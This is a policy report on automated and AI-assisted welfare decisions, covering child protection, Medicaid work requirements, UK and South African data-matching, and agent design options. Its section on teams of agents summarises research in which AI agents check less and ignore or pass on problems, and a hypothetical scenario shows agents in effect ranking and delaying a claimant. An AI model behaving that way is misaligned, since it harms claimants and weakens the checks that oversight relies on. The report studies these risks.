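*Precarity* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2021) simulated repeated decisions instead of a single one. Its 10,000 simulated households had incomes, savings, expenses and health based on US statistics. Each month for ten months, an automated system decided whether to give each household a benefit by comparing the household's current income with a fixed threshold. A favourable decision could raise that income by 10%, and an unfavourable one could cut it by 10%.

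They scored each household's instability with an index from earlier research on employment:

precarity = 0.2 × starting position + 0.8 × variability × (1 + net decline)^1.2

Variability depends on how evenly a household's time is spread across different states and how often it moves between them. Suppose one household spends four months out of poverty and then four months in it, while another switches every month over the same period. Both are poor half the time, so a simple count or average would treat them the same. But the first changes state once in seven opportunities and the second changes all seven times, so their variability scores are 0.38 and 1.

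The researchers found that unfavourable decisions did much more damage to some income groups than to others, and that policy interventions could reduce the damage. This is plausible, but the model's design makes a result like this likely. For example, suppose a lender approves households earning at least $3,000 a month, and each decision moves their income up or down by 10%. A household that starts at $3,000 would earn about $7,800 after ten approvals, while one that starts at $2,990 would earn about $1,040 after ten refusals. The $10 difference grows to more than $6,700 only because the example assumes that each decision changes income by 10% and that income determines the next decision.

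In the Swedish study of credit records, economists measured how much people's wages changed when a bad mark was removed. A simulation built on estimates like these would be more credible than one built on a round number. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of what makes people's lives precarious.

Simulations can show that a harmful mechanism is possible and help an agency decide what to measure. For example, if a conclusion reverses when refusal carries a 30-point penalty instead of none, the agency should find out the actual penalty before it relies on the model. But a simulation can't measure how many real people have been harmed.

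### A child-protection algorithm that reduced hospital admissions

Most of the cases so far involve systems that turned out worse than their own checks suggested, but the system studied in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) seems to have turned out better. The paper reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see an algorithm's risk score for some households, chosen at random, but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children.

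The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. It came from a fairly simple statistical model that relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. The workers could look up nearly all of this history themselves, and they were free to ignore the score. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

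The researchers then linked the children to hospital records from the whole state.

| Outcome | Without the score | Estimated effect of the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Combined index of six kinds of hospital visit | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The evidence of a benefit is good but not overwhelming. The researchers chose the six hospital outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them into an index. All six estimates pointed towards less harm, although none was significant at the 5% level by itself.

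Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, with more investigations of children who later came to harm and fewer of children in better health. They did not investigate more families overall or simply choose those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers with the score did not have to piece together a family's history, which left them more time to discuss what had changed.

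The county could not have found this benefit in its own records. New reports about the children fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in foster care placements. An agency that judged the tool by those figures might have scrapped it. Checking for harm in another institution's records can therefore keep an agency from dropping a useful system, as well as help it identify a bad one.

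### Who benefited from the score

According to the estimates, the score helped disadvantaged children most, shrinking the gaps in hospital-recorded harm between black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and other children by roughly 50–80%. But these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software problem.

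The trial included only about 170 black children. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the rates were similar. Some of the groups in that comparison had only a couple of dozen children. The trial gives reason to doubt that an algorithm trained on historical data must widen disparities, but it is weaker evidence that this one narrowed them.

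The result also depends on people making the decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, partly because workers knew details of the new allegation that were unavailable to the algorithm. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, so they calculated this comparison rather than testing it. The result gives little support for letting an AI agent open or close such cases by itself.

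Other agencies have had worse experiences. Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon have abandoned predictive tools in child welfare. Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing a child welfare agency for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Algorithms there made decisions less consistent and gave caseworkers extra work repairing the problems. The study also describes one simple tool that led to better outcomes after the agency invested heavily in using it properly. Observation of this kind can reveal burdens on staff that hospital records don't contain, but it can't establish whether fewer children were injured.

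### What each method needs

| Method | Records | Assignment | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented applications | Responses at each stage | Random names and files | The researchers have correctly estimated how an early decision changes later files |
| Dividing a gap between stages | Cases linked from first decision to last, with later outcomes | Near-random at each stage | Decision-makers affect later risk only through the decision studied |
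| Simulation | Realistic starting data | None | The model correctly describes what each decision does to a person |
| Randomised trial | People linked to outcomes at other institutions | Random | One group's treatment does not affect the other group |

Random assignment doesn't help much if the harm is rare and the trial is small. About 12 in every 1,000 children in the Colorado comparison group had a hospital visit with a maltreatment diagnosis. Even with more than 4,600 children, the trial had only a 30% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one it estimated. A single benefit office testing whether an agent's mistakes lead to evictions could easily face the same problem, and might have to pool its results with other offices.

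AI agents would make some of these methods easier to use. An auditor can give an agent thousands of matched pairs of files without wasting any employer's time. But the Michigan method relies on some screeners and investigators being much stricter than others, and that variation disappears if one agent handles every case in the same way. An agency that wanted to measure the agent's effects would have to create variation itself, for example by sending a random tenth of cases to human staff and recording which ones.

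## AI agents in American benefit offices

A 2025 federal law requires American benefit offices to check people's eligibility far more often, and many states are considering using AI to help with the work. The best-documented tools so far help staff and applicants but don't decide who gets a benefit. Nebraska began enforcing the law's Medicaid work requirement eight months early, mostly with ordinary database checks. Its first results show the kinds of mistakes an AI agent doing the same job might prevent or multiply.

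### More checks and a penalty for errors

The law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, changes both Medicaid and SNAP. From 1 January 2027, many Medicaid recipients aged 19 to 64 must work, volunteer or join a work programme for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, according to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. They can also qualify by earning $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Parents of children under 14, pregnant women and people too ill to work are among those exempt. According to Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, the work requirement affects about 20 million people in 44 states.

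States must also check these people's eligibility at least twice a year. Indiana and New Hampshire plan to check every quarter whether people are meeting the work requirement, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Each extra check is another chance to lose someone's paperwork, as it was in Indiana. Suppose each check wrongly removes 3% of the eligible people who go through it, at random, and nobody gets back on. Then 3% lose their cover in a year with one check, about 6% with two, and about 11% with four.

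GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports that the law expands SNAP's work requirements and shifts some costs to states according to their payment error rates. These rates count overpayments and underpayments to households on the programme, including payments to households that do not qualify. Wrongly refusing a household or cutting it off does not raise a state's rate.

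Forecasts of the Medicaid losses differ widely. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and over 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a think tank, expected between 4.9 and 10.1 million to lose it in 2028. Both forecasts predate a delay that CMS announced in November.

### The deadlines in December 2026

On 13 November CMS offered states what it calls a hold harmless period. A state that accepts will still assess whether people meet the work requirement, but until July 2027 it will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it.

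| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Last day for states to tell CMS that they want the delay |
| 1 January 2027 | The work requirement takes effect, and states without the delay can start refusing and removing people |
| 30 June 2027 | Last day for applications and renewals that the delay can cover |
| 2028 | People who are too ill to work need stronger proof |

By 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). More than two dozen states have sued to block the stricter requirement for proof of illness. Democrats have promised to vote to repeal the whole work requirement when they take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto the repeal.

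The delay won't protect everyone. States will still send people questions and notices about the work requirement, according to *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the requirement. Most states won't have time to rewrite those notices to explain the delay. Some people may therefore wrongly conclude that they no longer qualify and not apply, and no count of refusals would include them. Most of the people missing from Medicaid in Indiana had likewise never enrolled.

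### What the systems may do

Six state agencies have committed to using AI for the new Medicaid checks and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). The tools these agencies are adopting or considering have very different powers.

In May 2026 the non-profit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a pilot of the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Anthropic's Claude model. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects their benefits and get an answer with sources and suggested next steps. The caseworker still makes the decision, and the Navigator takes no action on a case, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. A wrong answer could still mislead every caseworker who asks the same question, but as with shared hiring software, the developers could correct the error for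 everyone at once.

Code for America and Anthropic plan to add tools that review eligibility documents and draft messages to clients. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. An accurate document reader might have matched the lost payslip in the invented case to the right file. But if a tool recorded a monthly wage as a weekly one, a caseworker who saw only the extracted figure would have little reason to doubt it.

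Nava, a company that builds government services, has developed an agent that fills in benefit applications. Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes trials with caseworkers in Riverside County who help families apply. The agent asks for missing information at the start, works through the online form, and pauses rather than guess something important, such as a client's income. The caseworker can stop it or take over at any point. Before submission, the caseworker reviews a list of the answers, each labeled with its source.

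Nava found that asking for approval at every step can backfire, because tired caseworkers start accepting whatever the agent suggests. The company also notes that caseworkers are responsible for what the agent does, but their clients are the ones affected by its mistakes. If the agent enters the wrong income, for example, the client could be refused a benefit or accused of misreporting. To gauge trust and accuracy, Nava measures how often caseworkers press the stop and take-control buttons. A low number could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that caseworkers have stopped looking for them. Nava could find out which by planting a few errors in practice applications.

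Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in California, uses an AI program called "Angelica" to phone people whose Medicaid is due for renewal. *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* (Kreidler, 2026) describes how Angelica called a 41-year-old cleaner, spoke to her in Spanish and booked an appointment for her paperwork. The program moved the appointment when she had to work, and she renewed in time. Kern has spent about $370,000 on the software and says it would otherwise need 40 full-time staff. Because Medicaid pays the plan to cover its members, the plan has a financial reason to keep them enrolled. County officials make the decisions, so the main risk is that the program fails to reach someone or gives them wrong information.

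Kern introduced the reporter to the cleaner, so the cleaner's good experience may not be typical. Many members would have renewed without a call. If Kern can't call everyone at once, it could choose at random whom to call first and compare their renewal rate with that of members not yet called.

Systems that decide cases pose the greatest risk. Florida's legislators put money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, according to Axios. Checking could range from pointing out a missing document to closing the case, and the downstream risk depends on which of these the system is allowed to do.

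### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska applied the Medicaid work requirement, which covers about 70,000 people, to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing recipients from 1 July. Before the launch, officials expected that 72% of them would not have to do anything because databases would already show that they were working or exempt, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. The databases include Medicaid claims and records held by credit rating agencies. In late July the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs that the actual share was about 74%. He expected around 200 people to lose cover on 1 August and said staff were reviewing every denial several times.

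The state released its first data in September. The table uses the analysis in the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| People who lost cover or whose applications failed | At least 1,090 |
| Share of losses at renewal that were procedural | 92% |
| Share of clearly explained refusals of applicants that were procedural | 84% |
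| Other applicants not enrolled, for "any other reason" | 4,434 |

If paperwork for the new rule kept out all 4,434 unexplained applicants, the total would be about 5,500 instead of 1,090. The state calls the launch very successful, pointing out that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt and that 93% of existing recipients kept their coverage, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

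A procedural termination doesn't prove that the person was eligible. Some people may have ignored the letters because they knew they didn't qualify or had found other insurance. But PBS News' *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* describes someone whom the state wrongly removed after they reported being unemployed.

None of these accounts attributes the losses to AI. Nebraska's automatic checks compare people's records with an income threshold or a list of medical codes. Local clinics and advocates blame many of the problems on poor training and too few staff. The governor had said the state would not add workers for the new rules, and in July he froze hiring across the government. When a Tradeoffs producer tested the state's helpline, she waited about 30 minutes, lost one call and had trouble with the Spanish-language line.

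The automatic checks seem to work best for people with regular wages. Of the 2,449 people who renewed because they met the activity requirement, 97% met it through their income. Volunteers, students and people paid in cash leave fewer records that a state can search, so they probably have to send in more documents.

Gonshorowski treats the number of appeals as the best warning that Nebraska is removing the wrong people. There were none when he spoke, because nobody had lost coverage yet. The interviewer objected that some people with a strong case will never appeal. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings that nobody appealed were overturned on review, which supports the interviewer's objection. Nebraska would learn more by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen people who had lost coverage.

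Outsiders will be slow to notice a problem. Nebraska is one of 16 states where the only enrolment figures for this group are federal ones that arrive six months late, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. But the private insurers that run Medicaid plans learn promptly who has been dropped. They also know where those people live and which doctors they were seeing, so their records would be a good place to start studying what happened to them.

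### From lost cover to care, debt and work

Eli McCreary of Omaha learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He told NPR that a hospital later phoned to say that he no longer had Medicaid and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid for them himself. When he called for help, a representative told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests, and had to wait another month to see a specialist.

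Nebraska automatically exempts people whose medical records show a serious illness and a sign of its severity, such as a hospital stay. Someone with a new diagnosis may not have such a record yet. That could explain what happened to McCreary, but his account doesn't establish the reason.

The best evidence on a larger group comes from Arkansas, which introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy the following year. In 2020 the health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues published a phone survey of low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. Among people in the affected age group who had lost Medicaid in the past year, 56% had delayed care because of the cost and half had serious problems paying off medical debt. Both figures were significantly higher than among people who had stayed on Medicaid all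 year.

That comparison is weaker than the one in Indiana. People who lose Medicaid may already be having a worse year than those who keep it, for instance because they have moved house or separated from a partner, and this could also raise their debts. Still, losing health insurance very likely makes people on low incomes put off treatment.

The survey's employment result is stronger because it compares Arkansas with the other states. Employment did not rise over 18 months. This counts against Gonshorowski and other supporters' argument that work requirements will help people move out of poverty, although he also hopes to connect recipients with job programmes. The result doesn't show that people lost jobs because they lost cover.

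| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missing paperwork leads to lost cover | Strong, from Nebraska's own data, though not on how many of those people were eligible |
| Lost cover leads to delayed care | Fairly good, from the Arkansas survey and individual accounts |
| Lost cover leads to medical debt | Moderate, from the same survey |
| Delayed care or debt leads to less work | Plausible, but not shown for people who lost cover under a work requirement |

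If people who lose health coverage become sicker and work less, they could then fail the work requirement itself. In an invented example, a man with asthma earns $640 a month from 64 hours' work at $10 an hour, which is enough to qualify. He loses his coverage because of a missing form, stops buying his inhaler and begins to miss eight hours' work a month, which reduces his income to $560. When he reapplies, he no longer meets the requirement, and an auditor would find that the office was right to refuse him.

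### The case for limited use, and the objections

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and Himaja Nagireddy, a doctoral student there, argue that AI could reduce such losses if states use it only for suitable tasks. Their JAMA Health Forum article, summarised by Stanford Health Policy, recommends starting with objective questions that reliable data can answer. One is whether a county's unemployment rate is high, since states can exempt people where jobs are scarce, as Nebraska did for Dawson County after a plant closed. Language models can also find a specific fact in a scanned payslip or a doctor's handwritten notes, and flag uncertain cases for staff.

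Mello and Nagireddy think AI could approve many people automatically and leave staff more time for complicated cases. They warn against using it to decide whether someone is "medically frail", which requires judging how far a condition limits a person's ability to work. They also expect states to have to choose which mistakes to avoid, since a state that removes fewer eligible people will probably keep more ineligible ones, which risks federal enforcement.

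Critics doubt that states will be this careful. Kevin De Liban, founder of the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut thousands of people's hours of home care. He told Axios that the state had not estimated how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody there could explain how the algorithm worked. He thinks states that can't vet such technology properly should use simpler methods.

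The vendors' past performance partly supports the critics. Thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors for the new Medicaid work, and 16 of them use a company whose earlier eligibility algorithms prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. In October 2025, four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors about errors in Medicaid systems. *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2025) reports that failures in systems run by Deloitte have caused people to wrongly lose health coverage, and that faults can take years and millions of dollars to fix. These were mostly failures of conventional software, but an AI agent that relied on the same faulty records could make the same mistakes even if it reasoned well.

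The timetable makes this harder. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that no state has had enough time to change and test its systems, rewrite its notices and train its staff. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, recommends trying AI in a few small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. Her advice is sensible, but enrolment will probably fall anyway once states enforce the work requirement, and that could hide a drop caused by faulty software. To tell the two apart, offices would need to introduce the software at a different time from the work requirement, or in some counties before others, as Indiana did by accident.

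The two sides partly agree, since Mello and Nagireddy also warn that a rushed or overly broad rollout could make the law's effects worse. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what would happen without AI. If a state would otherwise hire and train enough caseworkers, there is little reason to take the risk. In a state that won't add staff, such as Nebraska, people who aren't approved automatically often have to return a form within 30 days.

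### An agent that can approve but not refuse

One way to get the benefit of automatic approval with less of the risk is to let an agent approve cases but never refuse them. If the agent can't find enough evidence that someone qualifies, it sends the case to a caseworker.

Suppose 10,000 people are due for renewal, and 9,000 of them are eligible. An agent approves 7,000 people, 70 of them wrongly. The other 3,000 are 2,070 eligible people with incomplete records and 930 ineligible people. Caseworkers correctly decide 90% of the cases they review, for eligible and ineligible people alike.

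| Design | Eligible people who lose cover | Ineligible people who keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses everyone it can't approve | 2,070 | 70 |
| Agent only approves, and staff review all 3,000 others | 207 | 163 |
| Agent only approves, staff review 2,000, and the rest lose cover at the deadline | 828 | 132 |
| Agent only approves, staff review 2,000, and the rest keep cover until staff reach them | 138 | 442 |

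The agent is equally accurate in every row. Removing its power to refuse cuts wrongful losses by 90% if there are enough staff. If there aren't, the losses depend largely on what happens to unreviewed cases. In the third row, the agent refuses nobody, yet 690 eligible people lose cover because a deadline passes. An office that adopts this design should also stop its other software from closing cases that are still waiting for review.

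The design in the fourth row keeps the largest number of eligible people enrolled, but also the largest number of ineligible ones. In Medicaid, the government bears most of the cost of those wrong approvals. In SNAP, recipients can bear part of it, because a household may have to repay benefits it received through the office's own mistake. If an agent wrongly approves someone for $200 a month and nobody notices for six months, that person could owe $1,200. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system show how badly collecting such debts can go. An office could limit these debts by having staff check a random sample of the agent's approvals every month. A state also has a financial reason to avoid this design in SNAP, since wrong approvals raise its payment error rate and wrongful closures don't.

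An agent that can approve cases but not refuse them can still treat groups unequally. If it approves 80% of people with regular wages and 40% of people with irregular ones, people in the second group are three times as likely to have to wait for a caseworker and look for documents. Counting the agent's refusals would miss this difference because there are none in either group. Assessors should compare how long each group waits and how many people in each eventually lose coverage.

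Caseworkers may also come to see every case in the queue as suspicious, because the agent has already declined to approve it. Nava found the same problem with too many approval requests, except that here caseworkers would be accepting an implied refusal. It might help to show caseworkers which document is missing and leave out any score or recommendation.

CMS's delay applies a similar rule to whole states, which can approve people under the work requirement but can't refuse them for failing it. States could use those six months to test their software by recording whom it would have removed, then having staff contact a random sample of those people to find out how many were working or exempt. If a state found a mistake this way in March and fixed it before July, nobody would lose coverage because of it.

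The delay could also help researchers measure later harm. If some states start removing people in January and others wait until July, researchers could compare missed treatment and medical debt in the two groups, the way Wu and Meyer studied enrolment in Indiana's counties. They would need data from before January, which states and insurers can still set aside.

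## When one system's output becomes another's input

When an American Medicaid office checks whether someone works, it relies on records that other organisations made for their own purposes. Britain and South Africa have let such records stop or block payments before anyone checked them against the person's circumstances. Neither country's system is known to have used AI agents, but agents that pass findings to one another could repeat the mistake across more institutions.

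### Trips with no recorded return

British families can generally keep receiving child benefit during a trip abroad of up to eight weeks. In August 2025 the government announced that HMRC, the tax authority, would compare claims with the Home Office's travel data to find families who had emigrated. The government expected to save £350 million over five years. If the data showed a parent leaving and not coming back, HMRC suspended the benefit and asked for proof that the family still lived in Britain.

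By late October HMRC had suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants. Some really had emigrated. But families in Northern Ireland told reporters they had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, then driven across a land border with no routine passport checks. Other parents had booked flights they never took.

HMRC could have caught many of these mistakes by checking its own payroll records, because employers tell it whom they pay. It had dropped that check to speed up the process. After the press reports, HMRC apologised, restored the check, and promised to review the suspended cases and give people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

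A check like this can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 of a million families have emigrated, and the travel data flag all of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the others as having left for good. Although the data are right about 99% of the families still in the country, 9,900 of the 19,900 flags, about half, are false. If a payroll check then clears 80% of the wrongly flagged families and mistakenly clears 5% of the emigrants, 1,980 of the remaining 11,480 flags are false, or 17%. The check would help less when parents are self-employed or out of work.

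A family with two children lost about £43 a week while its benefit was suspended. HMRC's review can establish which families were eligible, but not which of them missed a rent payment in the meantime.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants automatically. It looks for their names in tax, home affairs, unemployment insurance and student aid databases, and it checks with their banks whether they received more than the R624 limit that month.

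In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the regulations authorising both checks were unconstitutional. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, records that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. SASSA refused people listed in them without finding out whether the entry was correct or why it existed. The bank check treated every deposit as income, including money an applicant was holding for someone else.

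The campaigners who brought the case also complained that the bank check could count the same money twice. For example, a man with no income gets a one-off gift of R1,000 and gives R650 of it to his sister, who also has no income. The check would count R1,650 between them and refuse both for that month, although they have an average of R500 each.

| Record | What officials took it to mean | Missing check |
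|---|---|---|
| British travel data with no return journey | The family has emigrated | Whether a parent is on a British payroll |
| Entry in a South African government database | The applicant has income or other support | Whether the entry is still correct |
| Deposits above R624 in a month | The applicant has enough income | What the money was for |

Stricter rules in April 2022 coincided with a steep fall in the number of people getting the grant. Applications dropped from more than 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so anyone monitoring only that rate would have missed the fall in approvals.

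*Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), an article by a legal scholar, attributes the fall to the new digital process. That explanation is too simple, because the same rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which a later settlement raised to R624. The rules also ended every way of applying except online. The judge dismissed the government's suggestion that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from a relative or their chief.

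Nobody has a reliable count of wrongful refusals. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the campaigners cited a 33% database error rate and said that 99% of applicants' appeals fail. They had given the High Court an estimate of 35%, from a 2021 report by university researchers. The researchers inferred that figure from the age of the unemployment data, which were one to two years old, and from how often South Africans move in and out of work. This makes many errors likely, but the estimate is not a count of actual cases.

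The 99% figure may also reflect either weak appeals or a process that could not recognise strong ones. Under the rules the High Court examined, appellants could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application. For example, someone refused because of a job that had ended a year earlier couldn't send proof that it had ended. The government's lawyers conceded that this was too narrow, and the judge ordered the agency to accept new evidence.

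Getting approved did not guarantee payment. Both sides agreed that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants did not receive their money each month.

The government has appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers argued that bank and database checks prevent fraud and that no system handling millions of applications can be perfect. SASSA's counsel said that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their records corrected.

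The argument about scale is serious but weaker than it looks. The agency could pay everyone who passes the checks and have staff review only the doubtful cases, or it could let applicants answer a specific question, such as "Did this R700 belong to you?", before refusing them. Both would cost something. The Treasury also objects to the rest of the order, which requires a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. It estimates that what the campaigners want would cost R93–139 billion a year.

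The appeal court had not ruled on the SRD grant by 25 November, and the social development department says it cannot finalise its policy on basic income support until the court does (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8.5 million people receive the grant.

The wrongful refusals are well established, since people described them in sworn statements that the government did not contest. The later harm is an inference from the grant's value, which was less than half the 2023 food poverty line of R760. Losing the grant very probably meant less food or more borrowing for many people, but the judgment gives no estimate of how many.

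### A social score that nobody designed

In the British and South African cases, officials at least decided which records to use. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examine emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which nobody could deduce by studying each part alone. One of their two scenarios is about social welfare and involves a risk they call implicit social scoring. The scenario is hypothetical, and this kind of exercise can identify a risk without showing how likely it is.

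A hypothetical case shows how such a score could develop. A benefit office, a housing office and a debt collection office each use an agent that can read and add notes in a shared case system. The benefit agent can't match a woman's payslip to her file, so it writes "income unconfirmed". The housing agent has a target for finishing applications quickly, and cases with notes take longer, so it leaves hers until last. Her supporting documents expire while she waits, and the housing agent writes "application incomplete". The debt agent offers instalments to people it rates as reliable. Because her file has two notes, it demands full payment of an old fine. When she can't pay, it adds a third note.

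All three notes are true, and no database contains a score for her. But someone who compared how the offices treat people with no notes, one note and three notes would find that the offices in effect rank them. She also has no decision to appeal, because no office ever judged her unreliable.

Agents that read each other's output could mistake one piece of evidence for three. Suppose 5% of applicants are dishonest, and a note is four times as likely to appear on a dishonest applicant's file as on an honest one's. A single note raises the probability of dishonesty from 5% to about 17%. Three independent notes would raise it to about 77%. If the second and third notes exist only because of the first, the probability is still about 17%, but an agent that can't see where the notes came from may treat it as 77%.

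Some of these steps have already happened without AI agents.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| One body's record leads another to withhold money | British child benefit and the South African grant |
| An unverified suspicion affects how other officials treat someone | The Dutch tax authority's fraud list |
| Officials treat the effects of an earlier decision as new evidence about the person | Dutch child protection workers who took parents' lack of money for lack of interest |
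| Agents at separate agencies arrive at a shared ranking without instructions | None in the benefit scandals |

The last step, which would make the score emergent, is the most speculative. It depends on how much information the agencies let their agents access. The American pilots mostly keep a caseworker between the software and the decision, and privacy law or incompatible computer systems may stop agencies from sharing notes at all.

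Sharing notes can help people too. If the benefit agent had written "we are still looking for her payslip", the housing agent would have had a reason to wait. A correction could also reach all three offices at once if each note identifies the decision it came from and disappears when someone reverses that decision.

To test for an implicit score before deployment, an assessor could invent matched pairs of applicants, add one irrelevant note to one file in each pair, and have the agents process both files through all three offices. If the applicants with the note end up waiting longer for housing, the agents are using the note as a score. Testing the housing agent alone would miss any further notes that the delay led other agents to write.

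### Teams of agents that check less

Teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent, even though people often hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

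Suppose an agent working alone catches 90% of errors, but in a team of three, each agent catches only 40% because it relies on the others. If the three miss errors independently, the team catches about 78%, still fewer than the single agent. If all three run on the same model and miss the same errors, the team catches only 40%.

Making one agent the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably help. For a benefit office, these results suggest making one agent or caseworker responsible for confirming that a record is current before anyone acts on it.

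The remedy would be harder to apply across agencies. The teams in the study worked on a common task, so one agent could be put in charge of safety. A housing office and a tax authority have different managers and legal duties, and neither can appoint a safety lead for the other. The study's tasks also did not involve claimants who might lose their income. Diffusion of responsibility could be worse between agencies, where each can assume that the agency that created a record has verified it, but the study did not test this.

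*Worse Together* (2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, simulated four settings where people shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone.

A benefit office is often short of staff time. Suppose caseworkers have 400 hours a week and each case takes one hour. If the agents of 500 claimants each ask for an update once a week, and each reply takes 12 minutes, the replies take 100 hours and the office decides 300 cases instead of 400. Asking may still make sense for each claimant, especially if the office deals first with people who complain.

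That doesn't mean one agent should serve all claimants. The simulations had no government with a budget to protect. An agent run by the benefit office would have to advise people on challenging the office's decisions, and any mistake it made about the rules would affect every claimant. A simpler fix for the example would be a page where claimants and their agents could check a case's progress without taking up a caseworker's time.

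### Agents on the claimant's side

Claimants are already using AI to deal with governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. The paper includes ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search in its definition of agents, so much of what it describes is people pasting generated text into a form themselves.

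The study searched for cases in 12 countries, using a language model that suggested 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. The search found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Nine of the cases were in benefits and social protection. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84.

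In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. Some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

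The study can't show that AI caused these surges or how common they are. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. An office with a backlog may also prefer to blame AI rather than its own staffing. On the other hand, officials are more likely to notice strange letters than a rise in neatly completed forms, so the search probably missed some cases.

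More claims are not necessarily a problem. If eligible people used to give up because an appeal was too hard to write, a surge may mean that they are now getting a hearing. But Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the German claimants had become more likely to win. A surge could include both good claims that people would once have abandoned and weak ones that they would not have bothered to write.

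Governments can respond quickly by charging fees, requiring people to come in person, limiting requests or closing online channels. Governments had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to reduce demand, but warn that they put off poorer people, people with weaker digital skills and others who are already vulnerable.

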